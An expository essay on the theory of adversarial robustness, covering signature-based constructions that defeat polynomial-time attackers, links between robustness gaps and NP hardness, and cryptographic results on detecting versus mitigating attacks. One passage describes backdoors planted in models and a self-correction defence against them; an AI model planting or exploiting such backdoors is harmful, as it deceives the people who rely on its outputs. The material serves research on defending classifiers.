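On product distributions under Hamming distance, a polynomial-time attacker does nearly as well as an unlimited one. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody constructed a classification problem where limiting the attacker to polynomial time does help the defender, assuming that certain cryptographic tools are secure. An unlimited attacker can fool the classifier for this problem by changing relatively few bits, but a polynomial-time attacker fails even if it is allowed to change a constant fraction of the input.

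### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the system under attack. In the game that Garg and colleagues define, the challenger draws labelled examples from $D$, trains a classifier $h$ on them, and draws a fresh example $(x,y)$. The attacker receives both $x$ and its label $y$. It may query $h$ and a sampler for $D$ before outputting some $x'$.

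Besides the ordinary labels, the classifier may output a special symbol $\star$, which means that it has detected tampering. If the attacker leaves the input alone, it wins when $h(x) \neq y$, so rejecting an unaltered input counts as a mistake. Otherwise a classifier could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If the attacker changes the input, it wins only if

$$d(x,x') \le r, \qquad h(x') \neq y \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x') \neq \star.$$

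(The paper prints the third condition as $h(x') \neq x$, which compares a label with an input, but its proofs use the condition above.) The game compares $h(x')$ with the original label, which is the corrupted-instance test, so the attacker doesn't need to query the ground truth.

A learner has computational risk at most $R(n)$ against a budget $r(n)$ if, for every polynomial $s(n)$, attackers built as circuits with at most $s(n)$ gates win with probability at most

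$$R(n) + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The last term is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. This term is necessary because an attacker always has some chance of guessing a secret. The paper omits the plus sign, which turns the sum into a product. With the product, a classifier with a constant base error of 1% could not satisfy the definition for any $R(n) \le 1$, even if the attacker had no budget.

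### Signing every input

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing key produces a short signature for a message, and anyone with the verification key can check it. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who knows the verification key and has seen a signed message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a different one.

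Garg and colleagues start with a problem $Q$ and a classifier $h_Q$ that has base error $\mu$ but is vulnerable to changes of $r$ bits. Their first idea is to sign every input with the same key and have the classifier reject any input whose signature is invalid. The attacker can still find a misclassified $x'$ near $x$ but cannot sign it. But the classifier then needs the verification key, and a learner is supposed to receive only examples. If it could receive extra information, one could give it a robust classifier.

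The final construction attaches a key to each input instead. It generates an example as follows:

1. Draw $(x,y)$ from $Q$.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and use the signing key to produce a signature $\sigma$ of $x$, with length $\ell(n)$.
3. Encode the verification key $\mathrm{vk}$ as an $n$-bit string $[\mathrm{vk}]$, using an error-correcting code that recovers the key even if up to $\gamma n$ bits are wrong, for some constant $\gamma$.
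4. Output $(x, \sigma, [\mathrm{vk}])$ with the label $y$.

The code prevents a different attack, in which the attacker looks for a verification key close to the original one whose signing key it knows, and then signs $x'$ itself. With at most $\gamma n$ changes, it cannot make the decoder return a different key. The new classifier is

$$h_n(x,\sigma,[\mathrm{vk}]) = \begin{cases} h_Q(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under the decoded key,}\\ \star & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

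By Theorem 8 of the paper, $h_n$ has computational risk at most $\mu$ against a budget of $\gamma n$. An attacker that leaves $x$ unchanged gets either $h_Q(x)$ or a rejection, so it succeeds only if $h_Q$ is wrong on $x$. An attacker that changes $x$ must forge a signature for a new message under the original key. With unlimited computation, it can do this by trying all $2^{\ell(n)}$ possible signatures, so the risk of $h_n$ against such an attacker with budget $r + \ell(n)$ is at least the risk of $h_Q$ at budget $r$.

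The signature must be short enough that an attacker with unlimited computation needs only a small budget, but long enough that a polynomial-time attacker cannot try every possibility. A length of $(\log_2 n)^2$ bits meets both requirements. For $n$ around one million, this is 400 bits, and the chance of guessing a particular signature is $2^{-400}$. Known signatures this short rely on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary signatures require.

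The original problem $Q$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, so the encoded key eventually makes up almost the whole input. The attacker can then rewrite all of $x$ and the signature within its budget and still fail.

### A classifier that must always give a label

A system that reads traffic signs has to act on some label even if it suspects tampering. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for such cases, in which the classifier must output 0 or 1 and cannot reject an input. Each input contains encoded versions of $x$ and the verification key, along with $n$ copies of a string. The string is a valid signature of $x$ if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the $n$ copies is a valid signature.

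This classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. An attacker can change its output from 1 to 0 only by damaging every copy, which takes at least $n$ bit flips. The attacker can change the output from 0 to 1 only by forging a signature, which a polynomial-time attacker can do with only negligible probability. The computational risk is therefore negligible for budgets up to $\gamma n$. An attacker with unlimited computation can find a valid signature and write it over one copy, changing at most $\ell(n)$ bits. This works on every input with label 0, so the risk is 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

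But a slightly different classifier, which outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid, would not need cryptography. An attacker with a budget below both $n/2$ and $\gamma n$ can alter fewer than half of the copies and cannot change the decoded $x$ or key. Every altered input therefore keeps its original label, even if the attacker has unlimited computation. So the second construction proves a gap for a particular classifier, on a problem that also has an efficient classifier with no gap. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a gap for one classifier does not rule out a robust classifier for the same problem.

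### The gap under the error-region test

Both theorems use the corrupted-instance test. The error-region test also needs a correct label for inputs that $D$ never generates, such as a message with an invalid signature.

In the first construction, suppose that the correct label of $(x,\sigma,[\mathrm{vk}])$ is always the correct label of $x$, and that a rejection counts as an error. The attacker can then flip one bit of $x$. The old signature is almost certainly invalid for the changed $x$, because otherwise flipping a bit would be an easy way to forge signatures. The classifier therefore rejects the input, so even an efficient attacker achieves a risk close to 1.

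A more natural definition treats an input with an invalid signature as void and makes $\star$ its correct label. The classifier is then wrong exactly when the signature is valid and $h_Q$ mislabels $x$. The proof of Theorem 8 still works. An efficient attacker cannot sign a new message, so the adversarial risk it causes stays within a negligible amount of $\mu$. If $h_Q$ is vulnerable under the error-region test, an attacker with unlimited computation can move $x into the error region of $h_Q$ and forge a signature for the result, so the gap remains. Letting the efficient attacker query the ground truth doesn't help it forge signatures, as long as a polynomial-time program can compute the correct labels.

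The gap also holds for average budgets. An efficient attacker that changes at most $\gamma n$ bits succeeds with probability at most about $\mu$. To reach a risk of $\rho$, it must therefore change more than $\gamma n$ bits on at least a fraction $\rho - \mu$ of inputs, up to a negligible term. Its average budget is then at least about $(\rho - \mu)\gamma n$, whereas an unlimited attacker needs at most $r + \ell(n)$ if $h_Q$ has risk $\rho$ at budget $r$.

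In the second construction, whether the gap exists depends on the correct label for an input with one valid signature and $n-1$ invalid ones. If one valid signature is enough for the correct label to be 1, the classifier's error region is empty, so even unlimited attackers cannot succeed and the gap disappears. If the correct label is 1 only when most copies are valid, a single forged copy causes a mistake and the gap remains. Both labelings agree on every input that $D$ generates, so no amount of data from $D$ could show which is correct.

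### Why the attack on product distributions fails here

Suppose that $x$ consists of 10,000 uniformly random bits and $h_Q$ has a base error of 1%. As before, an unlimited attacker can raise the error-region risk of $h_Q$ to 99% by changing at most 234 bits, and the efficient attack of Etesami and colleagues needs about 303 changes on average. If we add a 400-bit signature and a one-million-bit encoded key from which the decoder can remove 100,000 errors, an unlimited attacker needs at most 634 changes for a risk of 99%. An efficient attacker needs at least 98,000 on average if the signatures are secure. The efficient attack can still find a misclassified $x'$ with about 303 changes, but the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for it.

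This does not contradict the theorem for product distributions. The signature has to match both $x$ and the key, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's method works for dependent coordinates only if each new coordinate is drawn conditionally on the altered values before it. But an evasion attacker starts with a complete input, so every redrawn coordinate that differs from the original counts as a change.

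If $x$ comes first, the attacker can change it to $x'$ and redraw the rest by generating a new pair of keys and signing $x'$. The result is a valid input that the classifier gets wrong, but its encoded key differs from the original in more than $\gamma n$ positions. If the key comes first, the attacker has to forge a signature on $x'$ that matches the old key. Completing a partly fixed input can therefore be infeasible even though drawing a complete one from $D$ is easy.

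Letting a classifier reject inputs would not protect it on a product distribution, because the efficient attacks can move inputs into any sufficiently probable set that the attacker can recognise, including the set of inputs that the classifier accepts but mislabels.

### A gap requires hard problems

The signature constructions depend on unproven assumptions. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose the learner and the sampler for $D$ are efficient, the computational risk is at most $R$, and unlimited attackers reach a risk of at least $\rho$, where $\rho - R$ is at least one over a polynomial in $n$. Then an efficient program can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution,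 but no polynomial-size circuit finds one with more than negligible probability.

In the proof, a program trains a classifier $h$, draws $(x,y)$, and writes a formula whose solutions are the successful attacks on $x$. This is possible because a computer can quickly check whether a candidate $x'$ is close enough to $x$ and whether $h$ mislabels it. The formula has a solution with probability at least $\rho$, but an efficient algorithm should find one with probability only about $R$.

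To widen this gap, the program combines many independent formulas and requires solutions to at least a fraction $(R+\rho)/2$ of them. With enough formulas, such solutions almost always exist. Any efficient algorithm must still fail with noticeable probability, because otherwise an attacker could use it to attack a single input too often. Requiring solutions to many of these combined puzzles at once makes the algorithm's chance of success negligible.

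However, the proof needs attackers that can inspect the classifier, and in the game they can only query it. The formula contains a full description of $h$, which a black-box attacker does not have. This makes no difference for a fixed sequence of classifiers, because the attacking circuit can have the description built in. But for a learner that produces a new classifier each time, the theorem as stated is false unless the attacker is also given the description.

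To see this, suppose that inputs are uniformly random and the correct label is always 0. The learner picks a secret random pattern of $(\log_2 n)^2$ bits and outputs a classifier that returns 1 exactly when the input starts with that pattern. An unlimited attacker can find the pattern by querying every possibility and write it into any input, so the risk is 1. A polynomial-time black-box attacker has only a negligible chance of finding it. This gap requires no unproven assumption, but anyone who can read the code sees the pattern immediately. (It is also consistent with the efficient attacks on uniform bits, because the base error is smaller than one over any polynomial.)

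The signature classifier passes the stricter test because it contains no secret, so showing the attacker its code does not make forgery easier. But nobody can currently prove a gap of this kind without an unproven assumption, because by the converse, such a proof would also prove that P and NP differ.

The converse also does not show that such a gap would be useful for cryptography. The program generates hard formulas but not necessarily their solutions, while a one-way function requires hard problems that come with known solutions. Garg and colleagues ask whether a robustness gap is enough to construct a one-way function.

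### Hardness for the learner

Limits on computation can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may require too much data, it may require too much computation, or researchers may not have discovered the right algorithm. They show that the computational explanation is possible and give evidence against the one based on data.

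Their evidence about how many examples are needed concerns problems in which a robust classifier exists for every distribution in some family. The number needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so with $2^d$ candidates it is proportional to $d$. The learner tries every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest robust error on the examples, which may take exponential time. They state the error-region test in their introduction but use the corrupted-instance test for these results, so the results do not conflict with the exponential lower bounds on the number of examples needed for error-region robustness.

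For the third explanation, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in $d$ dimensions that can be learned efficiently, but not robustly, with a simple linear classifier. A polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn a classifier that withstands large changes. But a learner that uses only statistical queries, which return approximate averages over the distribution instead of individual examples, cannot efficiently achieve robustness even to small changes. It needs exponentially many queries, even if each answer is exponentially precise.

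In the task, the two classes differ only in a hidden, random low-dimensional subspace. The classes are far apart there, but many of their averages match those of an ordinary Gaussian, so the queries reveal almost nothing about where the subspace is. Many standard training methods fit the statistical-query model, but nearest-neighbour classification does not. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for all efficient learners but do not prove it. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan later used cryptographic assumptions to obtain similar separations.

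In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give a task that shows this kind of hardness with a single bit. Each ordinary input contains a public encryption key, a readable bit $y$ and an encrypted copy of $y$. The correct label is always the encrypted bit. A learner can classify ordinary inputs perfectly by returning the readable bit.

The attacker can flip the readable bit with almost no computation. The correct label stays the same, but an efficient classifier cannot tell that the two bits no longer match, because doing so would break the encryption. If it is accurate on ordinary inputs, it must be wrong on nearly all the altered ones. A classifier that contained the secret key could ignore the readable bit and make no mistakes, but the defender lacks the computation to find the key.

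Garg and colleagues combine the two kinds of hardness. They apply their first construction to a problem for which no polynomial-time learner can find a classifier that withstands unlimited attackers. Signing the inputs then makes an accurate but fragile classifier robust against efficient attackers. This requires a version of the construction in which $Q$ grows with $n$. They claim in a corollary that any efficient learner's risk against unlimited attackers approaches 1. This cannot hold when there are two equally common labels, because a classifier that always outputs 0 then has a corrupted-instance risk of 1/2. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a low error on each class separately.

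Gluch and colleagues summarise the signature result as a case where no classifier withstands attackers with unlimited computation. The corollary proves less, because there may be a robust classifier that no efficient learner can find.

### How artificial is the construction?

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their example is ad hoc. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier at all. They also argue that efficient attackers might fail on natural problems too, because a long input can be altered in exponentially many ways. This is a reasonable motivation for further research, but the number of possible alterations is not evidence that a successful one is hard to find. Uniform bit strings can also be altered in exponentially many ways, and efficient attacks succeed on them. Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classification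 or another natural problem has a similar gap.

The construction's protection comes from the signature, which exists before the attacker acts. The underlying classifier is as fragile as before. A camera that signs its photographs could offer similar protection in practice, but so could any program that rejects altered files, even one without a classifier. The system also rejects inputs with harmless changes, such as a single bit of $x$ flipped by noise. The definition of computational risk does not count this as a failure because the input has changed.

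The protection also depends on how distance is measured. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an attacker can choose a misclassified $x'$, sign it and submit a valid input. This attack fails only because changing the encoded key exceeds the budget. If the budget covered only changes to $x$, the attacker could replace the key without using any of it, and the gap would disappear. A spammer who writes a new message, for example, has no reason to keep somebody else's key. A system with one trusted signing key would stop this attack, but its classifier would need information that the standard learning model does not provide.

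### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

The signature classifier's defence is to detect tampering. A defender could instead try to label adversarial inputs correctly, which Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) call mitigation in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. They prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, partly because a defender who can recover the correct label can detect an attack by checking whether the original classifier's prediction differs from it.

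Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use mitigation against backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model fail on inputs chosen by whoever planted them. Their method does not need to detect the backdoor. It relies on a property of some ground truths called self-correction, which is easiest to see for a parity function. If $c$ is a parity function and $s$ is any bit string, then

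$$c(x) = c(x \oplus s) \oplus c(s),$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying. To classify $x$, the defender draws a random $s$ and computes $h(x \oplus s) \oplus h(s)$. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, whatever $x$ the attacker chose. If $h$ has a base error of 1% on uniform strings, the result is wrong with probability at most 2%. Repeating this 15 times and taking the majority reduces the probability of error to less than $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for every input.

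This is consistent with the lower bounds for uniform bits, because those bounds apply to a classifier that keeps its 1% base error, and self-correction removes nearly all the errors the attacker could aim for. Self-correction also protects against attackers with unlimited computation, as long as they choose $x$ before the defender draws $s$. But it requires a ground truth with a known algebraic structure, which a task like image recognition does not have.

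In generative tasks, a question can have many correct answers, so a disagreement between two answers no longer reveals an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The mitigating defender needs far fewer examples when answering than in training. The result assumes three cryptographic tools: secure signatures, encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement.

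The later paper with Struss gives a version based on computing time. Each question represents a stage of a long computation, and a correct answer is a new question that advances the computation by a certain number of steps. An attacker can therefore feed a published model its own answers until the next one would require more computation than the training used. Encryption hides the stage, so the model cannot detect when it has reached this point. A defender can continue from there by doing additional computation after seeing the question, roughly the square root of the training computation. Every published model whose running time stays well below that amount remains vulnerable.

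Gluch and colleagues prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either a defence or an attack that transfers to all defenders below a certain size. The successful side needs roughly the square of its opponent's computation. They build on *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which included a third possibility, a watermark that lets a model's owner prove ownership. In both papers the attacker may submit any input, however far from an ordinary one, but must avoid being flagged unusually often. The classifier's answer must be correct for the submitted input, as in the error-region test.

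The guarantees are weak for a practical defender. For one choice of constants, the attack makes every small defender wrong on at least 21% of questions while changing its flagging rate by at most two percentage points. If no such attack exists, the theorem provides a defence, but that defence counts as successful if its error under attack is at most 54%, or if its flagging rate on the attacker's questions differs from its ordinary rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.
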